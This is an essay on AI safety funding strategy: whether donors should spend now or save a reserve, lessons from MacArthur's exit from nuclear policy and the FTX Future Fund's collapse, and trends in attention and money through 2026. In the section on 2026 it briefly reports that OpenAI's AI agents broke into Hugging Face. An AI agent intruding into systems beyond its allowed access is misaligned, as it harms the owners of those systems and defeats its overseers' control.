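A funder could save money now to pay those experienced people through a lean 2028, or spend it on hiring or training people today. AI safety funders are far apart on which is better. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 percent of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an August 2026 reply from Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, put the figure at 30 to 50 percent. Averaged over the time that remained, the two estimates are about 1.5 percent and 9 to 15 percent a year.

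The two sides disagree about whether money will do more good before or during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very fast as a result. Both sides think one could come soon.

### The case for spending now

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the bluntest case for spending now, which a reader quoted in a comment on the forum copy of Manifund's reply (Carol N, 2026). He thinks that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as fast as possible to make it go well, because money saved for later will arrive either after humanity has lost or when it is winning and has plenty of funding. He accepts some hedging between possible futures, but not investing in AI companies to donate more later, because that could make the problem worse.

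Manifund argues for spending now on practical grounds. A new organisation needs time to work out what to do and to earn other people's trust, and extra money later can't replace that time. Funders also learn which grants work by making some and checking the results.

*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay for people who owned shares in AI companies before Anthropic went public, compares an early grant to an investment. The grant lets an organisation hire sooner, and some of those recruits become mentors, so the organisation can use more money well later. Early policy successes can grow in the same way. The US Civil Rights Act of 1957 was limited, but it set precedents for the much stronger laws of 1964 and 1965.

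*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) points out that how much an early start helps depends on the work. Choosing a field's direction and helping it grow are worth more early. So is research in which each step needs the result of the one before, because hiring more people later does little to speed it up. Work on a specific threat is often better left until the threat is close, since people are bad at predicting years ahead what they will need. Training alignment researchers belongs mostly in the early group, while testing a particular AI model has to wait until the model exists.

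*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the related choice of how an AI company should divide its computing power between safety research, making its models more capable, and serving customers. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent when the starting risk is lower. This supports the idea that safety knowledge is worth more when it arrives before dangerous systems do. But a company can reassign computers much faster than a funder can produce a good researcher, so Gan's percentages don't apply to donations.

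Those who favor spending now also expect money to be plentiful later. Anthropic has already pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, other people's AI shares will have too, and the $10 billion might be 1 percent of annual philanthropic funding of $1 trillion. If a donor's impact is proportional to its share of the total, the delayed gift does a fiftieth as much good.

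Taken literally, that assumption means that doubling everyone's donations would achieve nothing. It is more sensible to assume that each doubling of total funding does the same amount of good, but this makes waiting look slightly worse, because the early gift doubles the total while the later one adds 1 percent, or about a seventieth of a doubling. The weak point is the trillion-dollar figure, since nobody has given money on anything like that scale and much of what new donors give will go to other causes.

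Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool for calculating the best spending schedule. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They put actual spending at no more than 3 percent. Manifund's range falls within theirs, and MacAskill's figure is well below it. In most cases, though, the best schedule did only 5 to 15 percent more good than simply spending the interest.

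### The case for saving

The older argument for saving is patient philanthropy, which holds that donors who care about the distant future should often invest now and give more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* traces it to work by the economist Philip Trammell and others on donors with a low discount rate, who value a future benefit almost as much as one today. Investment growth gives these donors a strong reason to wait, though a risk that could end civilisation before they give is a reason to spend sooner.

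*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives results from a toy model by Michael Dickens, who writes about when to donate. If AGI is probably a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. If it is a decade away, the best plan is to spend 5 percent a year for ten years, then 1 to 2 percent if AGI still hasn't arrived. Even on the ten-year schedule, a donor would finish the decade with about 60 percent of the original money, before investment returns. The model leaves out the delay between paying for research and getting it, and accounting for that delay would favour somewhat earlier spending.

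MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Tom Davidson expect AGI soon and still favour saving. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. They think money will still be useful after AGI arrives, because during an intelligence explosion donors could pay for AI researchers instead of looking for scarce human ones, and direct them to neglected work such as interpretability or defences against pandemics.

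Their plan depends on AI labour being good enough to replace people and safe enough to trust with alignment research. Manifund objects that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment looks a lot like letting AI take over. MacAskill worries instead that good philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that have to be learned one after another, however much thinking AI can do. He would still fund the best current opportunities, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and work that prepares donors to spend faster later. Manifund thinks such preparation is much the same as ordinary giving now, so the two sides are closer on what to fund than their percentages suggest.

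Part of the remaining disagreement is about values. Carol N explained that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. Someone with that view may care more about steering the future during the intelligence explosion than about avoiding extinction beforehand.

These arguments are for saving until money can achieve more, which is different from saving for a lean period. The more modest case for a reserve is that a field can use only so much money well in one year, as the overly fast expansions of physics and biomedicine showed. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its spending in that area. When the foundation looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

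The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, thinks the field has too little money. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, it tells outside donors that it can usually recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last ones its main funder makes. This appeal for donors doesn't contradict Favaloro. Some good projects are a poor fit for a particular funder, and a field can lack money for those while its largest funder struggles to find more grants of its own.

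Saving also gives a donor time to learn. In a discussion under *Reasons to sell*, one commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose $1 for a favourite project today is worth as much as $1.70 for the same project next year. Because the donor may find a better project by then, $1.40 that can go to any project next year might be worth as much as the $1.70. The donor should then save if the return would be above 40 percent, rather than above 70 percent. Other commenters replied that much of what donors learn in a year comes from funded projects, so donors would learn less if they all waited.

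The strongest argument for a reserve uses a premise from the case for spending now. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that a donation does more good when total donations are low, so the community should spread its giving over time. The essay predicts that later donations will be high, which makes this a reason to give now. If donations later collapse, the same reasoning favours having saved some money.

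### A rule for one dollar

The following rule puts these arguments together. Let a dollar spent now be worth 1. Saving it is better if

p·R·L + (1−p)·N > 1

Here p is the chance of a lean period, and R is the share of the reserve that survives it. L is the value of a dollar during the lean period relative to a dollar now. N is the later value of a saved dollar, including any investment growth, if no lean period comes.

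Suppose L is 3, because other funders have left and good people are about to lose their jobs. Suppose N is 0.5, because without a lean period the field will have plenty of money.

| p | R | Value if a lean period comes (p·R·L) | Value if none comes ((1−p)·N) | Total | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.25 | Save |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 | Spend |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.53 | Spend |

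If the reserve is completely safe, spending now and saving are equally good when p is 0.2. When p is 0.3, saving is worthwhile only if the reserve keeps at least 72 percent of its value.

The last row shows what happens to a reserve held in AI shares if they fall by 80 percent. The same fall would cut donations, so the reserve would lose most of its value just when it was needed to replace them. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied $40 billion a year of expected funding to two stock market listings, so the donations at risk are large.

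AI shares might still look like a good investment. If they tripled whenever no lean period came, and each dollar was still worth half as much as a dollar today, N would be 1.5. The total would be 0.18 + 1.05 = 1.23, almost the same as for the safe reserve in the first row. But the lean period contributes 0.90 to the safe reserve's total and only 0.18 to the shares' total. A funder who looks only at the totals could end up with a profitable portfolio but be unable to pay its grantees when they most need the money.

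Some donors hold AI shares as a mission hedge, an investment that gains value as the problem they want to fix gets worse. *Reasons to sell* partly accepts this argument but argues that the AI safety community has overdone it. Very high returns on AI companies probably mean that powerful AI is close, in which case donors will wish they had spent earlier. And if every donor's shares rise sharply at the same time, each extra dollar does less. So N may be much lower than 1.5 even if the shares triple.

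The rule applies to one extra dollar, not to all of a funder's money. As a reserve grows, each added dollar is worth less because it pays for less urgent work. So a funder who finds the first dollar worth saving may still want to spend most of the rest.

### How forecasts change the answer

Forecasts of AI progress are the biggest source of disagreement. In *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience*, Cook called AI timelines the main crux and would almost certainly favour less spending now if AGI were unlikely to arrive this century.

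Few people in the field now expect to wait that long, but their estimates still differ by a decade or more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because AI had solved hard mathematics problems so quickly, and AI research, like mathematics, has many well-defined problems on which a system can check its own progress.

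Two weeks later, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The two differ mainly on whether AI systems can keep making AI research more efficient without more computing power. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that they can.

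The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has one of the shorter timelines. He sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected several other forecasts that people revised in November after a report by METR, and noted that there were still many sceptics.

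These dates affect p because a longer wait leaves more time for a lean period to start. Suppose two people agree that the chance of one starting in any two years is 10 percent. If the first expects superintelligence in 2030 and the second expects it in 2040, they should put the chance of a lean period before then at about 19 percent and 52 percent, respectively. With a safe reserve and the same values of L and N, the first person gets a total of 0.98, which narrowly favors spending the dollar now. The second gets 1.80 and should save it.

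Forecasts also affect the estimated chance that saved money arrives too late. Suppose that money is worthless after an intelligence explosion, and that p is the chance of a lean period if no explosion comes first. The total must then be multiplied by the chance of no explosion before the funder needs the reserve. In the first row of the table, Erdil's upper figure of 20 percent reduces 1.25 to 1.00, which makes saving and spending now equally good. Christiano's one in three gives 0.83, and Kokotajlo's figure gives less than 0.63.

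Much of the case for spending quickly depends on the assumption that money will become worthless, which MacAskill would reject. Some donors, by contrast, give short timelines extra weight because they think their work matters more if AGI comes soon. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* examines how good the future is likely to be if AGI comes later, and finds reasons to expect it to be better and reasons to expect it to be worse. For example, more countries and companies might share the benefits of AI, but China would probably have more influence over it.

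### Which numbers are guesses

All four inputs are guesses to some degree, though a funder can largely choose R. Cash and short-term government bonds should keep most of their value if AI shares crash, apart from losses to inflation. A funder can check R by calculating its reserve's value after an 80 percent fall in the value of AI companies, including the effect on its other investments and expected donations.

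There is at least a starting point for estimating p. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) reports asking roughly five people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One of them had got an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. This is hardly a forecast, but funders could commission proper ones and compare them with the prices of options that pay out if shares fall. They would also need to estimate how often a fall in share prices leads to a fall in grants, because p is the chance of a lean period for AI safety, not for investors.

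L is the least certain value. Another of the people Chen asked suggested that funding would be worth much less after a crash, presumably because a crash would mean that dangerous AI was further away. If L were only 1, the first row of the table would come to 0.65, and saving would be worse than spending now. The example of the team that stops work for two years also gives a low figure, since keeping that team going at a quarter of its normal pace returned only about 1.2 times its cost. A value of 3 is plausible only if the costs that example left out, such as recruiting and training new staff, are large.

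Studying past funding cuts could narrow the range for L. Researchers could follow people who lost their grants, compare those who got emergency money with similar people who did not, and count how many were still doing safety work several years later. Leaving out people who quickly found other funding would exaggerate what the emergency money achieved.

Evidence about N should arrive sooner. Over the next year or two, funders can see how much of the new Anthropic money reaches AI safety and whether good projects still go without grants. If most of that money goes to other causes, a dollar saved in 2026 will be worth more than Manifund expects.

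## What happens to people and skills when a main funder leaves

A lean period can start with a funder exit, the withdrawal of a funder on which a large part of a field depends. Two recent exits differed greatly in how much warning grantees had. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, told the nuclear policy groups it supported that their money would end in about three years. In November 2022 the FTX Future Fund collapsed within days, and some AI safety researchers never received the grants it had promised them. Even so, AI safety recovered sooner than nuclear policy.

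### Careers that foundations paid for

Nuclear policy experts study treaties, inspections and crises. Most never design a weapon, so they need different skills from weapons laboratory staff. In the United States, many of them have depended on private money from the start. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist and government adviser, worried in the early 1970s that nobody would replace the arms control experts of the Second World War generation. McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, agreed, and in 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching. Harvard received $3 million and opened a centre that hosted more than 400 research fellows over the next 25 years.

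MacArthur followed in 1984 and gave $133 million to 655 people and organisations in about seven years. The money paid for fellowships, policy studies and efforts to improve relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Michael Krepon, an arms control expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said people like him could not have made a profession of this work without foundations.

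Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* also gives an example of what the money achieved. As the Soviet Union broke up, nobody had a plan for its poorly guarded nuclear weapons until researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution devised one. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* recounts that MacArthur's grantees contributed to the American programme that followed. There would have been no time to train these experts after the crisis began.

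Private funding shrank after the Cold War, and Ford turned to social problems at home. Ford had earlier tried to protect one of the centres it funded, Cornell University's peace studies programme, against the loss of its support. In 1978 it offered $500,000 towards a permanent endowment if Cornell would add $250,000 and pay the programme $30,000 a year, rising over time. Cornell accepted the money and provided some office space and administrative help, but it never made the yearly payments, and nobody at Ford held it to the agreement. The programme survived, and its weekly seminar still runs.

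The government let its own expertise shrink too. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) dates much of the decline to 1997, when Republicans in Congress forced the White House to fold the semi-independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department. In 2005 the Bush administration merged two of the department's bureaus that dealt with nuclear weapons. By the time MacArthur decided to leave, the field had been losing support for about 30 years.

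### Why MacArthur left

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear weapons one of its "Big Bets", programmes with a fixed end date and an ambitious goal. The goal was to end the production of material usable in nuclear weapons and eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur gave the field about $100 million from 2015 to 2020.

The consulting firm ORS Impact evaluated the programme in 2020 and found that the grantees had developed credible policies and helped to keep governments talking to one another. But according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the firm saw no "line-of-sight" to a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025, or to a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. MacArthur told its grantees in February 2021 that it would wind down the programme.

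Many of them thought the goal had been unrealistic. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, pointed out that experts had been working on these materials since the 1960s. The association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why MacArthur did not simply choose a different nuclear goal. Krepon objected more broadly that nuclear danger needs constant management and that every year without a catastrophe should count as a success. He also noted that MacArthur could afford to stay, because its assets had grown with the stock market.

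Joan Rohlfing, president of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, attributed the decision to changes inside MacArthur. A new president was reviewing its priorities, and the board knew less about nuclear issues than it had during the Cold War. The officer in charge of the nuclear programme had left to help lead another foundation. By mid-2020, Rohlfing said, the programme had no champions left. She was an outsider, but her account is compatible with the official one. A new president looking for programmes to cut could easily choose one that had missed its target and had nobody to defend it. If she is right, the field had come to depend on a single programme officer as well as a single foundation.

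MacArthur supplied between a third and a half of private funding for nuclear security. Rohlfing cited the foundation's own estimate of about 45 percent. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put MacArthur's grants at about $15 million of the $47 million that private donors gave each year, or about a third. The estimates probably differ because they count different organisations.

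Toma, who ran a network of peace and security funders, expected the gap to be only about $5 million a year. A newer funder, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give around $10 million a year to nuclear work. But Longview had recently received a grant, partly for nuclear weapons policy, from the FTX Future Fund, which had collapsed within five months of Toma's report.

MacArthur's final programme gave roughly $30 million in 52 grants over three years. This was about a third less per year than before, so the field lost some money immediately. The largest part, $12.8 million, was flexible support for ten established organisations. Another $5.5 million was for bringing new people and organisations into the field, and most of the rest paid for research on nuclear deterrence and on nuclear power as a response to climate change.

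### Jobs, institutes and newcomers

People in the field expected serious damage. Rohlfing predicted painful staff cuts and some closures. Toma had "very high confidence" that there would be a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

How badly an organisation suffered depended partly on its other donors. The Arms Control Association, with the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff, got $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget from MacArthur. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was safer. Its director, John Tierney, called it "very stable" in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, although MacArthur's decision to leave had surprised him. Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said in the same article that the exit was already disruptive.

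The fullest evidence is in the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). ORS Impact interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024, including grantees, other funders and outside experts. All ten established organisations had looked for replacement money, and nearly half had found some. Most still doubted they could carry on as before. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple were confident about the future.

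A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The field's leaders had stayed the same for decades. If this pattern is common, the field kept its senior experts but lost some of their possible successors, as public health departments did between 2017 and 2021.

This is thin evidence for a brain drain, because it rests on a few people's impressions and the interviews ended within months of MacArthur's last grants. MacArthur also commissioned the evaluation. The evaluation's summary reports 63 diversity policies and practices at the organisations that received money for newcomers, but not how many people left.

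Some grantees hoped a shake-up would help the field. Toma feared a brain drain but thought some organisations should merge or close. Funders sometimes keep a favourite group on "philanthropic life-support", with enough money to survive but too little to do its work well. *Why nuclear arms control is dead*, an opinion article in The Hill, suggested that MacArthur might have lost faith in cautious, step-by-step arms control. If the old methods had stopped working, giving the same organisations more money could have preserved the wrong skills.

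But losing a funder improves a field only if the weakest work tends to end first. The groups most likely to survive this exit had other donors but were not necessarily the best. If recent arrivals left first, the field also lost people who might have brought new ideas. ORS Impact concluded that parts of the old field were in transition or decline and that their replacements had not yet fully taken shape. Toma warned that recreating a field from nothing is much harder than repairing one.

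### The nuclear field in 2025 and 2026

The Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest private funder of nuclear policy work. In April 2025 it announced a group of funders that would provide up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million of its own over two years. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) said that investment in the next generation of experts had dwindled. If the group spends the full $10.2 million in two years, it will give about a third as much per year as MacArthur used to. Some of its members were already funding nuclear work.

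Nearly 500 projects applied for the consortium's first round of grants, and 12 received a total of $5.44 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The number of applications suggests that many people still want to do this work, but it doesn't show how many are experienced, and organisations short of money may apply for almost anything. On the same day, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations, including money for a training programme for new nuclear security professionals. Eight of those grants came from the joint round, so the totals overlap.

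Arms control has also weakened. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 and, under its terms, could not be extended again. In April 2025 the Trump administration proposed combining the State Department's two remaining arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, after layoffs at the Department of Energy and elsewhere. Experts who lose nonprofit jobs therefore have fewer government jobs to move to, and younger experts have fewer chances to learn by working on a real negotiation. These losses would have happened even if MacArthur had stayed.

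Some of the exposed organisations adapted. Four years after learning that it would lose a quarter of its income, the Arms Control Association was still briefing reporters and lobbying Congress, and had just hired a part-time communications manager. But this is only one organisation, and it may not be typical, since MacArthur had given it special recognition for its effectiveness.

### The fall of the Future Fund

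The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million. Another $34 million went to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and some of that money probably helped recruit people into AI safety.

Sixty of the AI grants came through the fund's "regrantors", a group of more than 100 people to whom it had given budgets to spend largely as they chose. Across all subjects, about two-thirds of the regrantors' awards were under $50,000, so a typical AI grantee was probably one person or a small project, unlike the established institutes that MacArthur supported.

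Nobody has published a full account of how much promised AI safety money was never paid. The $20 million covers commitments from the fund's first four months, and grantees had already received some of it. The bigger loss was probably future grants. At the same pace, the fund would have given about $60 million to AI work in a year, not far below Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2022. FTX executives also led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, but that money bought shares and was separate from the fund's grants.

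Grantees could not always rely on money they already had. FTX's creditors might demand it back, and some grantees felt they should return it even if no court ordered them to. Employers did not know whether they could safely pay staff with it. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited requests from these grantees and from those whose grants had never arrived. It also mentioned people who had expected money from one of the fund's grantees, so the losses reached people with no direct connection to FTX.

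### How quickly others stepped in

Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement, but it first paused most new commitments in AI safety and some related areas. It kept its existing promises and still considered urgent requests, and within days it opened the emergency application for the fund's grantees. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, announced emergency funding on 13 November, and a job-matching service for grantees appeared eight days later.

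The pause ended around the start of 2023. That January, Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* explained that the standard for new grants had risen sharply. Staff had ranked the foundation's grants from the previous 18 months in the affected areas. By value, about 40 percent would clearly have met the new standard, and up to 70 percent would have under some conditions. The same standard applied to people who had lost FTX money, so the rescue would not cover all of them.

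Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value during 2022, mainly because share prices fell, yet it recommended a record total of more than $650 million in grants across all its causes, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It could keep giving because it had been spending slowly and so had money in reserve. Even after the losses, it calculated that its spending in these areas could roughly double before it would be on course to use up the money within about 20 years.

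As in the nuclear field, people disagreed about how much to save. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's first announcement argued that if the weakest fifth of FTX's projects were not worth funding, they should close, perhaps with three months of funding to help people move on. Another replied that the fund's staff had already judged these projects and could say which were best. He thought the people and ideas were as good as before, so each extra dollar should now do an unusual amount of good.

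The case for closing some projects was probably stronger here than in nuclear policy, because the Future Fund had typically approved its regrantors' choices within 72 hours, checking mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. But most of the projects had only just started, so there was little evidence about which ones should close.

Individuals and small projects probably had the hardest time. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many grants to them, was still unusually short of money. The only figure for people moving to other work is the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy gave to support career transitions for some of the Future Fund's grantees. At $15,000 each, or three months' pay at $60,000 a year, that would have supported about 50 people. The real number could be quite different. The grants covered all the Future Fund's subjects, not only AI, and some recipients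 may have moved to another job in AI safety.

### Why AI safety recovered sooner

The two cases suggest that notice matters less than having another funder who can pay. MacArthur's grantees had three years and flexible money to look for donors and plan cuts. Even so, most of the established organisations found no replacement money in that time, and those that did may have replaced only part of what they lost. The Future Fund's grantees had no notice, but a larger funder already knew the field and had staff who could assess their work.

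The nuclear field had no comparable funder. Carnegie's nuclear programme has given more than $160 million since 1983, an average of about $4 million a year. Its recent grants may well be larger, but it would have had to increase its giving hugely to replace MacArthur. AI safety also had other donors, and still does. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $34 million in 2025, most of it for AI.

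Open Philanthropy and Nonlinear offered emergency money before ChatGPT came out, so the later rise in attention to AI safety can't explain their offers. That attention did create jobs, which gave people who had lost a grant more options in 2023 than they would have had a year earlier.

Nuclear danger also became more prominent in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Bronson saw a large rise in interest among the *Bulletin*'s readers under 35. But that interest could not replace a foundation's funding, and neither MacArthur nor any other large donor changed course. Public attention seems to help a field's experts only when it leads someone to employ them.

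The length of each funder's involvement also mattered. MacArthur had supported nuclear policy for about four decades, and some organisations had built permanent staffs around its grants. The Future Fund lasted less than nine months, and many of its grantees had recently been doing other work. Those who could train AI models also had skills that companies wanted, while specialists in treaty verification have a much smaller job market.

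This comparison unfairly favors AI safety, because the nuclear field lost its largest donor, while AI safety lost only its second-largest.

### Lost income and lost skill

In both cases, the financial losses are much better documented than any loss of expertise. For nuclear policy, there are figures for MacArthur's yearly grants and for its share of one organisation's budget. For AI safety, there are partial figures for the Future Fund's commitments. But neither exit has a known equivalent of the Fogbank failure.

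The AI safety workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so more people joined than left, though some of those who left may have been experienced. But the Future Fund had little time to produce experts whose skills depended on its money. When one of its newer grantees left the field, the loss was mostly of skills that person would have developed later.

The same is true of the newcomers who reportedly left nuclear policy, but that field could also lose valuable skills without anyone leaving. MacArthur paid for unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries. These meetings depend on people who know and trust one another, and a list of contacts is a poor substitute. If the meetings stop, the experts may keep their jobs while their working relationships fade. A staff count would not show that loss, and the experts themselves might not notice it until a crisis or a new round of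 negotiations required them to work together again.

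## How far attention and money for AI safety could fall

When the Future Fund collapsed in 2022, AI safety lost money, but public attention was about to rise and the field's largest funder could still help. Next time, the field could lose attention and money together, because a fall in the value of AI companies would make many of its donors poorer and make its warnings look exaggerated.

### Attention since ChatGPT

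Attention to AI risk rose quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

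Politicians lost interest first. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an executive order that had required developers of such models to share safety test results with the government. The summit in Paris the next month was called the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there.

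The first director of the US AI Safety Institute left in February 2025. That June, the government renamed the institute and narrowed its role to being the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, concentrating on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessing foreign AI systems. Specialists in other risks therefore had less reason to stay. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger said that the American, British and other government institutes had struggled to keep staff, though he gave no numbers.

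The public did not become less worried during the political retreat. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50 percent of Americans were still more concerned than excited about AI. This is limited evidence of attention, because people can say they are concerned about something they rarely think about. Philanthropic money grew over the same period. Coefficient Giving raised its total giving by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion across all its causes (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

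Attention surged again in the second half of 2026. In July OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. Even the singer Sheryl Crow joined the discussion. Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, wrote that fears about AI had "broke containment" that week. The backlash came quickly too, in columns such as Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*

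This surge has brought in money and people. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) reported on spending before the November elections. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then set up an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that Tsimerman was very worried about AI but also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Recruits like him may stay in AI safety after news coverage fades, since AI has made their old careers less attractive.

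### Whether attention will fade again

Downs expected interest in a problem to fade if it harmed only a minority, came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was no longer exciting. AI safety largely meets the first condition. A catastrophe could affect everyone, but few people have suffered serious harm from AI so far, and present suffering is what keeps people thinking about a problem. Widespread job losses would change this, though the newly unemployed might ask for help finding work and show little interest in alignment research.

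AI meets the second condition. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and slowing AI development would cost shareholders, employees and governments a great deal of money.

It does not yet meet the third, because companies release new models every few months and some of the accidents are dramatic. But other AI news, such as a large stock market listing or a popular product, can displace news about AI's dangers, as the disputed presidential election of 2000 displaced news about genetically modified maize.

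By Downs's own account, interest in AI safety does not have to fade for good. Since 2022 it seems to have risen and fallen repeatedly in response to events, which is closer to how Peters and Hogwood see wars and energy crises. If the pattern continues, the next trough might resemble 2025, when the public was worried but few politicians were willing to act. A trough of a year or two would be short compared with the decades of neglect in nuclear policy, but the 2025 trough was long enough for the American institute to lose its director and much of its original purpose.

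Safety policy also has few natural political allies. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that many on the American right reject calls for regulation, while many on the left doubt Silicon Valley's claim that AI will soon transform the world. Events in the autumn of 2026 may have weakened the left's doubts, but a fall in AI share prices would probably revive them.

### Where the money comes from

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is still the main source of philanthropic money for AI safety, and gives mostly through Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's staff expected to recommend about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. That is about 14 times what the organisation gave to AI safety in 2022, although the $1 billion may include grants for AI work other than safety.

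The figure may also be too high. Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. In July, Coefficient had announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which funds global health charities. If that gift and the AI grants were paid in full this year, they would leave nothing for Coefficient's other work, such as animal welfare. So some of the money must come later, or one of the estimates is wrong.

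Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom could eventually give billions. In 2025, donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million through Coefficient across all causes, over twice as much as in 2024. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) expected AI safety grants from all funders to pass $1 billion a year soon and perhaps reach several billion.

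The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become another very large funder. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation held a stake of about 26 percent in the company, and that stake was worth around $130 billion. The foundation promised $25 billion for medical research and "AI resilience", meaning work to help society withstand harm from AI. Berger told Smith that Coefficient's interests overlap with the foundation's in both areas.

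Governments provide much less. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. AI companies also pay for their own safety teams but rarely publish the cost.

| Source | Known size | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | About $1 billion of AI grants expected in 2026 | Moskovitz and Tuna's investments |
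| Other donors who give through Coefficient Giving | Over $200 million in 2025, all causes | Varies by donor |
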